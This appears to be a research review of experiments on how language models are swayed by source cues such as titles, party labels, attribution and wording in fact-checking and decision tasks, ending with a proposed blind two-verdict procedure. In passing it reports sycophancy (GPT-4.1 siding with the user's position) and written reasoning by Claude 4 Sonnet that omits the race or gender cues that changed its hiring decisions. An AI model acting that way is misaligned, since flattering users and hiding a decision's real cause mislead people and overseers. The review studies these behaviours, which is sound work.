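When the researchers showed models the fourth message alone and asked for a statistical review, all six named the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the chats, impossible statistics swayed them almost as much as valid ones. Averaged over three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure when the statistics were impossible, and 68% when they were valid. GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference, 48% against 58%. Beyond the influence of the method, impossible statistics added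 about 74% as much influence as valid ones across the models.

The averages combine scenarios with very different results. In a marketing scenario, models named the flaw at most 23% of the time even in isolation, so they may have trusted the flawed source there only because they missed the flaw. In the investment scenario, where the flaw was easiest to spot, some models discounted the flawed source. The table gives the analyst's percentage of the four sources' total influence; an equal share would be 25%.

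| Model | Bare estimate | Method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 44 | 66 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 35 | 48 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 45 | 62 | 46 |
| Qwen 32B | 20 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 17 | 35 | 65 | 51 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit. Arguably, they should have trusted the analyst even less than when they saw no statistics, since the interval was either a mistake or an invention. The public health scenario supports Pradhan and Goley's conclusion better. Opus identified the flaw there, an implausibly high correlation, 96% of the time in isolation. Yet in the chat, the analyst had 84% of the influence with the flawed figure, compared with 75% with the valid one.

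The analyst's role can't explain these differences, because it stayed the same while the wording changed. In the investment scenario, an analyst who gave only an estimate had about as much influence as any other source. But the flawed statistic always came from the analyst, so the comparison can't show whether it would have influenced models more coming from the senior partner.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts asking for more care produce blanket scepticism, but their results are somewhat more encouraging. Given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, Opus moved 50% of the way towards the analyst when the statistics were valid and 28% when they were impossible. The checklist made it more suspicious of both, but much more so of the impossible ones. Few users could write such a checklist, since they would have to know the error in advance. *DialDefer* (2026) also describes attempts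 to reduce models' deference that over-corrected into scepticism.

A source's appearance also affects AI systems that do web research. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that search for material and write reports on it. The systems adopted false conclusions from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2% of the time. Format made a larger difference. The adoption rate was 61.0% for material that looked like a research paper and 37.5% for material that looked like a post.

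### What "someone said" does to a statement

Attributing a statement to anyone at all can change its effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described a scene to a model and asked how likely a further statement about it was. Other prompts added a new detail, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In Jhang's example of this reasoning, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly once one hears about a water-splashing festival nearby.

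When the prompt asserted the detail, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol changed its probability by an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction. When the prompt attributed the detail to "someone", the change was 5.4 points smaller, so about four fifths of the effect remained. The reduction was 4.8 points for OLMo-2 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3 8B. Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and 13 showed statistically significant reductions of 2.0 to 8.9 points.

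The models did not discount all hearsay by the same proportion, as a cautious listener might. For gpt-6.1-sol, most of the discount came from details that made the further statement less likely, while for OLMo-2 nearly all of it came from details that made the statement more likely. Attribution also made probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2% for gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang had no standard for how large the discount should be, and the models judged only how likely the further statement was given the reported detail, not whether the detail itself was true.

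Attribution had the opposite effect in the PolitiFact test by Jeoung and colleagues, where GPT-4 rated more statements true once it saw a speaker. The different baselines probably explain this. The model was meant to accept Jhang's unattributed detail as a fact, but to judge an unattributed PolitiFact statement as a claim. To isolate the effect of a title, an experimenter should therefore compare "a senator said" with "someone said" as well as with the statement alone.

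### Public office

None of these experiments changes only whether the speaker holds public office. Chalehchaleh and colleagues used titles such as "Congressman", but they varied only the gender. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) makes the closest comparison, testing models' preferences between kinds of sources, including governments and newspapers. According to Jhang's review of earlier research, models prefer institutions to individuals and social media when sources conflict, but the preference reverses when a less credible source's claim appears several times, though repetition alone is a poor reason for the change.

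A useful test would compare how much a model trusts a mayor's claims about their own city's budget with how much it trusts the same mayor's claims about another city's budget, where the title should count for little. If the model trusted both equally, it would probably be responding to the mayor's rank rather than to their access to budget information.

### Reliability or status

Titles and reliability usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one a model is following. Cases where prestige has little to do with the question help to separate them. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score applicants from 0 to 10, a judgment of merit rather than truth. Applicants from more prestigious universities scored 0.19 points higher on average in a comparison that balanced the universities' countries. The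 effect was 0.28 points for business loans, 0.16 for research jobs and 0.13 for health research grants, although it should have been largest for research jobs and grants if models treated prestige as evidence of research ability. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that models gave prestige more weight where it was more relevant.

The researchers found a much larger effect, 1.94 points, when an applicant had published in *Nature* instead of *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. This is weak evidence of bias, because a sensible evaluator would give an applicant credit for publishing in *Nature*.

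A more direct test is to state a source's reliability and then vary something irrelevant. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) stated a reliability of 0.8 in the prompt, which should have made the source's race irrelevant. When one model used a source's report, it gave the report roughly the stated weight, 0.85 for Black sources and 0.81 for white ones. But it set the report aside and declined to judge 46% of the time when the source was Black, compared with 9% when the source was white. After the researchers removed a definition from the prompt, the rates were still 27% and 3%. Training models to avoid racial stereotypes might explain this caution, but the model still used reports from equally reliable Black sources less often.

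Models seem to weigh titles more by status than by reliability. They can use a speaker's reliability when the prompt states it, and they correctly rank physicians above students. When they have to judge a source themselves, they mostly respond to outward signs of expertise, which an unreliable speaker can easily copy.

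## Telling a model to ignore the speaker's party

The simplest remedy for a party effect is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore the speaker's party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) tried this with four models in *LLMs as annotators*, and the party label influenced the answers about as much as before. Unlike fact-checkers, the models had to decide whether a statement took a positive or negative stance on immigration, which depends on what the statement means, not on whether it is true. Such instructions have worked better in some other tasks, but sometimes with side effects that would matter for a fact-checker.

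### Austrian manifestos with changed party names

The experiment repeats one that Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published in 2018. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013 and removed anything that gave away the party. They then added one of four party names at random, or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for..." or "We Social Democrats stand for...". Ten people labelled the statements as positive, negative or neutral/unclear towards immigration and multiculturalism.

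Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt started a new conversation, so a model labeling one version of a statement had not seen the other four. The researchers set randomness to the minimum, ran each prompt ten times and used each model's most common label.

The table shows how each party name changed the share of each label, in percentage points, compared with the same statements without a party. The People's Party row and the Freedom Party's neutral figure were calculated from the published coefficients.

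| Party name added | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

With no party name, the models called about 42% of statements positive and 33% negative. Adding the Greens' name raised the positive share to about 56%, and adding the Freedom Party's raised the negative share to about 50%. Random variation can't explain these shifts, at least for the Llama models, which gave nearly identical labels in all ten runs.

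The human coders reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but showed no detectable reaction to the two centrist parties, the Social Democrats and the People's Party. The models clearly reacted to the Social Democrats as well. Their reaction to the People's Party was much weaker, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements. The human experiment could have missed an effect that small.

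The models' 13.9 points for the Greens don't show that they are less biased than people, for whom Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found 22 points, because the two figures come from different calculations. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used the human study's method on the models in an earlier version of their study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, and got 45.6 points. That figure is for a middling statement, which the models would call neutral about three quarters of the time without a party name. The 13.9 points come from pooling all the statements, many of which are so plainly positive or negative that a party name makes little difference.

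The direction of the changes also differed between GPT-4o and people. When the Social Democrats' name appeared on statements that GPT-4o had called neutral, the model changed 18% of them to positive and none to negative. People changed about as many in one direction as in the other, as one would expect if they were unsure.

A model that uses the party here isn't necessarily making a mistake. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. A change of label is harder to justify when the statement is clear.

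The effect also depended on the topic. The researchers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no systematic difference between the parties. Adding any party name made GPT-3.5 label more statements negative and GPT-4o label fewer negative. Models may rely on a speaker's party mainly when they strongly associate that party with a position, as DeepSeek seemed to do with Chinese authors and Taiwan.

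### The request to disregard the party

Vallejo Vera and Driggers then tested three changes to the prompt. They asked all four models to answer as an "average citizen", as a "citizen with low information", or while "not taking into account the political party mentioned in the prompt". The rest of the task stayed the same.

The third request failed, as the party names still moved the labels in the same directions and by similar amounts. For the Greens and the Social Democrats, the shift towards "positive" was larger than with the original prompt. The article plots these results but doesn't give before-and-after numbers, so it is difficult to say how much larger. Analysing each model separately led to the same conclusion.

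The two "citizen" prompts also strengthened the effect of the left-wing names, although neither asked the model to ignore anything. The increase may therefore come from almost any change to the wording, and not from the request drawing attention to the party. None of the new prompts made a significant difference to statements without a party name, so they didn't just make the models more positive about everything.

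This is good evidence that one short request didn't work on these four models, all from 2024 or earlier, but weaker evidence about instructions in general. The request gave no reason why the party might mislead, and no guidance on statements whose meaning depended on the party. A model following the request could have answered "neutral or unclear" more often for vague statements, but nothing in the prompt suggested this.

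### Warnings, reasons and second attempts

More elaborate prompts worked better in the study by Jeoung and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans. They tried three remedies. In the first, they warned the model that people overestimate the traits that set a group apart, and asked it to answer "in light of this". In the second, they asked it to give reasons. In the third, they showed the model its first answer, repeated the warning and asked for a revised answer.

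These prompts weren't meant to make models ignore a party, because the questions were about the parties' positions. The score measures exaggeration, not truth. It uses the answer that most sets Republicans apart in the model's responses. The model's rate of giving that answer for Republicans is divided by its rate for Democrats, and the result is divided by the share of real Republicans who chose it. If a model answers "6" ten times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 25% of Republican voters chose 6, the score is 10 / 0.25 = 40. The table gives average scores on ten questions from a long-running American election survey. The voters' own answers to these questions score 17.8.

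| Model | Plain prompt | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

All three remedies lowered the scores of the four models that exaggerated most, often by more than half. Jeoung and colleagues found the same with a questionnaire about moral values. They write that the plain prompt always gave the worst score, but their table contradicts this. The warning raised Llama 3 8B's score on the election survey from 10.8 to 16.9, and some remedies slightly raised the scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen on the moral questionnaire.

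Llama 3 8B had little to correct. Its score was below the voters' own 17.8 with the plain prompt and stayed below it after the warning. The scores also varied so much between questions that one or two questions could account for the increase. So the warning may have done some harm, but this is weak evidence that warnings make stereotyping worse in general.

The large improvements may also be partly due to more varied answers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the score depends on how much those answers varied. Suppose a model always answers 6 for Republicans and never for Democrats. Jeoung and colleagues add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 21 to 1. If a new prompt makes the model answer 5 five times, 6 ten times and 7 five times for Republicans, its average for them is still 6, but the ratio falls to 11 to 1 and the score drops by almost half. Asking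 for reasons could easily make answers more varied.

### Instructions against bias in hiring

Researchers have tested such instructions most thoroughly on race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a race and gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to detailed principles for fair hiring.

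The instructions seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where Black and white applicants got interviews at nearly the same rate. Karvonen and Marks then kept the same instructions but made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, a gap of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

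Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. The difference in interview rates reached 15 points for some combinations of model, instruction and company. An employer who had tested an instruction only on the simple task would not have seen this difference.

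The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The instructions themselves may have caused this by making the models overcompensate. Every prompt in the main comparisons included an instruction, so those comparisons can't show whether the models would have been more or less biased without one. Karvonen and Marks did test whether Meta's language about diversity was responsible, and the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

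The encouraging results from simpler tests also deserve some caution. Many of those tests use a set of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that 91% of the groups of prompts differed in more than race. One version of a prompt about joining the army called a 30-year-old Hispanic woman "young", while another called an Asian woman of the same age "still relatively young". A gap measured with such prompts, or its disappearance, may therefore have little to do with race.

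### Treating groups alike without ignoring the group

Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of these decisions as proper minimal pairs and added a blind version of each, which left out race and used "they" instead of "he" or "she". This let them test whether an instruction made a model treat the groups alike, and whether it made the model answer as it would have without knowing the group.

They measured answers in *logits*, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's answer when given the person's race and gender and its answer in the blind version.

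| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The three most obvious instructions all moved the answers further from the blind ones. But they also reduced some of the differences between groups and weakened the overall pattern of bias. Both models still favoured Black people with every instruction, and Qwen still favoured women with two of them.

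These results are compatible because an instruction can move every group's answers together. Suppose a model's blind answer is 2 logits, and its answers are 2.5 for a Black applicant and 1.5 for a white one. The gap is 1, and each answer is 0.5 from the blind one. If an instruction moves both answers to 4, the gap disappears, but each answer is 2 from the blind one. Something similar happened here, since both models were more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than in the blind version.

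A model might treat Democrats and Republicans equally by rating more false claims from both parties as true. This would make it a worse fact-checker, but it would still pass an audit that only compared its treatment of the two parties.

The distances probably overstate the failure somewhat. The blind prompts seem to have had the ordinary wording, so part of each distance may come from the added instruction and not from information about the person's race. Adding the instruction to the blind prompts would separate the two effects. Large changes in logits also don't always change the answer, because a model that already gives "yes" a probability near 1 can shift several logits further toward "yes".

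### Why instructions fail

An instruction to ignore a cue leaves it in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. AlDahoul and Zaki could read a poster's job from a model's internal state almost perfectly, and a request to ignore the job wouldn't delete it. To test how much the cue's mere presence matters, Christian and Mazor showed models the full description of a person, then gave them a clean copy without race or gender and asked them to consider only the copy. The differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were still 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1 from those given without seeing race or gender, much further than with no instruction.

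To correct for a cue it can't remove, a model would have to know how much the cue had changed its answer. People are bad at this too. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out can't accurately say what they would have predicted. Instructing them to be accurate, or rewarding them for it, helps very little.

There is no sign that models can reliably report the effect either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, leaving nothing to report, but chance can't account for all of them, because interview rates in this test were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants.

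Written reasons are therefore a poor way to check whether a model followed an instruction. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in judging anonymised résumés, warns that an explanation can rationalise a biased decision without revealing its cause. The study compares decisions made with and without a request for reasons, so its evidence comes from the decisions themselves. A fact-checking service could similarly compare verdicts made with and without party labels.

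Without an accurate estimate of its bias, a model can also overcorrect. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

The clearest example comes from a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor gave the models both sides of 60 disputes, such as an argument between flatmates about washing up, and changed only which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured a position by 9.34 logits more when it was the user's. After the instruction "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor", it favoured the other person's position by 5.94 logits. Qwen still strongly favoured the user's side after the same instruction. Because an instruction may be too weak for one model and too strong for another, it should be tested on the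 model that will receive it.

Pradhan and Goley's checklist of errors worked better than their general requests to be careful, probably because it told the model what to look for in the evidence. An instruction to ignore the speaker's party gives no such guidance.

Better models won't necessarily solve this. They may follow instructions more closely, but *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that smaller models had weaker preferences between sources, so more capable models may also have stronger preferences to suppress. The newest models in these tests of instructions date from 2025, and current ones could do better or worse.

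### Instructions and truth verdicts

None of these tests measured truth verdicts. The Austrian study measured stance, and the others measured exaggeration, hiring and other decisions, or loyalty to the user. Jeoung and colleagues collected truth verdicts on PolitiFact claims with party labels, but they didn't tell the models to ignore the party in that test.

The results probably apply best to fact-checks of claims that are hard to judge. In the Austrian study, party names mostly changed the labels of statements that had seemed neutral without them. The equivalents in fact-checking are half-truths and claims about which the model has little evidence.

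An experimenter could test the instruction directly by running a label swap with and without it. If it works, the instruction should narrow the gap between the parties without moving either party's verdicts away from the blind ones. Adding the instruction to the blind prompts would show whether it changes verdicts even when there is no party to ignore. The prompts should also resemble real use, with a whole post and search results, because the hiring instructions failed only when the task became realistic.

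The claims would have to include some whose meaning depends on the speaker's party, such as "We have never voted to cut Medicare". A model that obeyed an instruction to ignore the party couldn't tell who "we" were. A better instruction might tell the model to use the party to interpret the claim, then judge the claim on the evidence. This is harder to follow than a simple ban, because the model has to use the party in one step and disregard it in the next.

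## Hiding the speaker from the model

A fact-checker can delete the speaker's party before the model sees the claim, instead of telling the model to disregard it. If a Democrat and a Republican post the same sentence and the model receives only that sentence, its label can't favour either of them. This works for any model, and nobody has to measure the model's bias first.

The guarantee covers only identical text, though. Politicians from different parties seldom write the same thing, and their words can reveal who they are. Some claims also can't be judged without knowing who made them.

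### Three Spanish leaders under one another's names

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, removed identifying names from 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Pedro Sánchez leads the centre-left government, Alberto Núñez Feijóo the centre-right opposition, and Santiago Abascal the radical-right party Vox. The researchers then had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b respond as 791 invented readers, each with a biography and a set of values. They showed each post to 300 of these readers, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. The readers could support the post (+1), reject it (−1) or stay neutral (0).

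| Name shown | Average change in support | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | −0.100 | 69.6% |
| Feijóo | −0.100 | 69.5% |
| Abascal | −0.191 | 64.6% |

These figures measure support rather than truth, and a reader could believe everything in a post and still reject it. A fall of 0.10 is equivalent to a tenth of the answers moving from support to neutral.

The effect of a politician's name varied with the reader's politics, which the averages don't show. Abascal's name lowered support by 0.288 among left-wing readers and 0.072 among right-wing readers, while Sánchez's name lowered it by 0.047 among left-wing readers and 0.129 among right-wing readers. The model had placed each reader on the left–right scale in a separate conversation, so the prompts for judging posts did not include the reader's politics.

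Part of the fall may come from naming any author at all. Before the experiment, Yeste and colleagues checked that the model recognised the three leaders but not two invented politicians. They didn't show the model posts under the invented names, which would have separated the effect of naming any author from the effect of naming these leaders.

### What the text still reveals

Deleting the leaders' names removes all these differences, but it doesn't make the posts anonymous. In one post, Feijóo mocked Sánchez for boasting about jobs and growth when Spain was at the bottom of the European Union. The redacted version replaced Sánchez's name with a placeholder for a political actor. It still attacks the government's economic record, so the prime minister is unlikely to have written it.

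Yeste and colleagues searched for such clues with a list of keywords, including references to the government by someone speaking for or against it. The list flagged 496 posts, or 46%, as implausible under at least one leader's name. Ruling out one leader doesn't identify the author, but the list also missed many clues. In most of the unflagged Sánchez posts that the researchers read, he still wrote as the government, for example by announcing what "we" were going to spend.

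Even the placeholder was a clue to the speaker's identity. In the larger collection these posts came from, it appeared in about 23% of Feijóo's posts and 25% of Abascal's, but only 5% of Sánchez's. When Feijóo or Abascal named one of the three leaders, it was almost always Sánchez.

With no name shown, Sánchez's posts had an average support of 0.47, Feijóo's 0.28 and Abascal's −0.35. The gaps between Abascal and the other two are much larger than the effect of any name. The model may have recognised Abascal, or the readers may have disliked what he wrote. His posts in the experiment were also more often about corruption than Sánchez's (54% compared with 5%). With no name shown, corruption posts had an average support of −0.04, compared with 0.24 for all posts.

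The prompt told the model not to guess the author, but Yeste and colleagues didn't test whether it guessed anyway. One result suggests it may have. Showing the true author's name lowered support by only 0.07 to 0.09, while showing an implausible name lowered it by 0.15 to 0.23. The true name would have less effect on a model that had already partly recognised the author. However, an implausible name could lower support simply because it clashes with the text.

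Deleting names still removes a lot of information, at least for a weak model. *C-QUERI* (2025) used BERT, a small and much older model, to predict the party of politicians asking questions in the US Congress. BERT was right 92% of the time when the text included names and 59% of the time when it didn't, the latter eight points better than always guessing the more common party. Current models can probably get more from the wording. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o and a small Llama model judged whether people leaned Republican or Democratic from their online posts alone.

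### How wording affects a blind verdict

A claim's wording can also change a verdict without revealing the speaker. For *PolBiX*, Jakob and colleagues made 930 pairs of claims that differed in one German word, such as the words for "social contributions" and "mandatory contributions". Annotators recorded whether the new word sounded more left-wing or right-wing, and whether it was judgmental, like "dirt slingers" for coal-fired power stations. Six models then labelled every claim true or false.

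All six models were less likely to label a claim "true" with a judgmental replacement than with a neutral one. According to the published coefficients, the judgmental replacement lowered the odds of "true" by between 46% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 87% (o4-mini). If a claim had an even chance of being labelled true with a neutral word, a judgmental word would reduce that chance to 35% for Llama 4 Maverick and 11% for o4-mini.

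Political leaning had a detectable effect in only three models, and the direction varied. For example, o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social issues and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Adding an instruction to be objective didn't solve either problem.

Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgmental wording matters more than political leaning. This is true of most of the models, but not clearly of Llama 4 Maverick. Using a right-leaning word instead of a left-leaning one lowered that model's odds of answering "true" by 43%, almost as much as using a judgmental word did. The annotators agreed only slightly better than chance about which way a word leaned, and errors in those labels would make the effect of leaning look smaller than it is.

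Some of the models' reactions to judgmental words may be correct. The annotation rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as stating the same fact, but if the government isn't a puppet, the second version adds a false claim.

If one party's politicians use harsher language, a model that isn't told who is speaking may call more of their claims false even when their facts are equally good. Rewriting every claim in neutral words might help, but the rewriting could be biased too. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages about the positions of German and Dutch parties and asked them to report each party's position, not to judge whether claims were true. One version of the test replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A".

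When the passage was clear, hiding the name made little difference overall. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which toned down German parties' language less when it didn't know which party it was describing. The far-right AfD's language changed most. If a model like this rewrote claims before a blind test, it might soften some parties' words more than others', and Jakob and colleagues' results suggest that this would change the verdicts. Whoever rewrites a claim should therefore change as little as possible, preferably without knowing the party.

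When the passages were vague, hiding the name made the models slightly more reliable for most parties, but it made GPT-5.4 and Qwen less reliable for BSW, a new German party. Other language models scored all these answers, and they agreed least about whether an answer had softened the original.

### Claims that the model already knows

PolitiFact chose Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" as its 2013 Lie of the Year. A model trained on many articles about the promise can identify him as the speaker without a label.

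It isn't clear how often this happens with less famous claims. DeVerna and colleagues found that models without web search were poor at reproducing PolitiFact's ratings, although the claims went back to 2007 and the ratings had been online for years. Those models had evidently not memorized most of the ratings. But a model could identify Obama as the source of a claim without having memorized which of six ratings it got, and the prompts in that test named the speaker.

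Newer models can often recall a party's position from its name. In another part of *Polistemics*, Peters and colleagues removed the passage and left only the party's name and the policy question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually said that the evidence was missing, but they often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. The test did not measure whether a model could infer the party from its position.

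Using only recent claims reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could partly reproduce some fact-checks published after their training data ended, because the claims were about older events, such as a fireworks display in Scarborough that was cancelled in 2022. Knowing about the event helps a model judge the claim and doesn't reveal the speaker. But politicians also repeat old lines, which a model may recognise.

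Web search is probably a bigger problem. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT models with search often linked to the exact PolitiFact article, which names the speaker. A model that isn't told who the speaker is may therefore find the name within seconds if it can search. To prevent this, one system could collect the evidence and remove the speaker's name before another gives the verdict.

The experimenter could easily test whether the model recognises the speakers by asking it, in a separate conversation, to guess who made each claim. If its guesses were no better than chance, the blind condition would be hiding the speakers reasonably well. If it recognised some of them, the experimenter could report the verdicts on their claims separately.

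### A procedure with two verdicts

A fact-checking service could combine blind judging with a check for claims where the speaker matters:

1. Replace words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as "I" and "our state", with explicit names. Add the date if it matters, and leave the other words alone.
2. Give the claim and the evidence to the model without the speaker, and let it answer "cannot tell".
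3. Give the same claim and evidence to the model in a new conversation, this time with the speaker.
4. If the two verdicts differ, or the blind answer is "cannot tell", send the claim to a person.

The earlier claim that illegal immigration costs "state taxpayers" over $3 billion a year came from Alison Littell McHose, a Republican in the New Jersey Assembly. The first step is to replace "state taxpayers" with "New Jersey taxpayers" and add the year, 2011.

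The best evidence is PolitiFact's article, but its headline begins "Assemblywoman McHose says", so the name has to be removed from the evidence as well. The evidence must still include the article's findings about where the figure came from and why experts doubted it, but it should leave out the rating so that the model can't copy it.

Suppose the model answers "False" when the speaker is hidden and "True" when it sees McHose's name, title and party. An editor should disregard the second verdict. Her title might matter if she had seen unpublished state accounts, but her figure came from an outside group, and the model already had that information. Her party might explain why she chose a high estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right. The editor might still change "False" to "unsupported", since the experts said that the true cost was unknown.

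Other claims are harder to blind. "I voted against the bill" has to become "Senator Smith voted against the bill", and the model can easily infer that Smith said it. "I saw the river flood Main Street" could become "A resident reported seeing the river flood Main Street", which omits the unnecessary name but keeps the relevant fact that the speaker was there. Someone has to decide what to keep for each claim, because a speaker's job or home state may be needed to understand the claim, may be evidence about whether it is true, or may be irrelevant.

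The number of disagreements could be large. In the PolitiFact test by Jeoung and colleagues, adding the party must have changed more than a tenth of GPT-4's verdicts. At that rate, a service that checked 1,000 claims a day would have to send more than 100 of them to people. Newer models may react less to party, but some of their verdicts would still differ because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Running each version of the prompt several times and comparing the most common answers would remove some of these false alarms.

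The two verdicts can agree and both be wrong. If the model recognised the speaker from the wording, or reacted to a judgmental word, it could make the same mistake both times. Editors should therefore also check a random sample of the claims on which the verdicts agree. A name can bias editors too, so they should write down a provisional verdict before they see who made the claim.

### Which steps have been tested

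After the nationality experiment, UZH gave similar but simpler advice. It recommended asking the question twice, with and without the source, or checking the answer with a second model. It didn't recommend rewriting the claim, which wasn't necessary in that experiment because the statements made sense without an author. Checking with a second model is the weaker option, because a model that sees the source may share the first one's bias, as the models in that experiment often did.

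Two verdicts also can't show whether a change came from this particular speaker or from having any speaker. Germani and Spitale found that o3-mini agreed 0.67 percentage points more with a statement by "a person" than with the same statement without an author, while the other three models agreed slightly less. A third verdict, with the claim attributed only to "a person", would help separate the two effects.

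| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Replace "I" and "our state" | No published test appears to show whether this improves verdicts |
| Judge with and without the speaker | Jeoung and colleagues did this for truth verdicts, and Germani and Spitale for agreement |
| Send disagreements to a person | Apparently untested |

Researchers have therefore used the two middle steps to measure bias but not to correct it. Germani and Spitale leave how to reduce the bias to future work.

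A trial could compare the full procedure with blind judging alone on several hundred claims that professionals have already checked. If editors nearly always kept the blind verdict, the second verdict, made with the speaker shown, would add work for little benefit, and a service could show the model the speaker only when the blind answer was "cannot tell".
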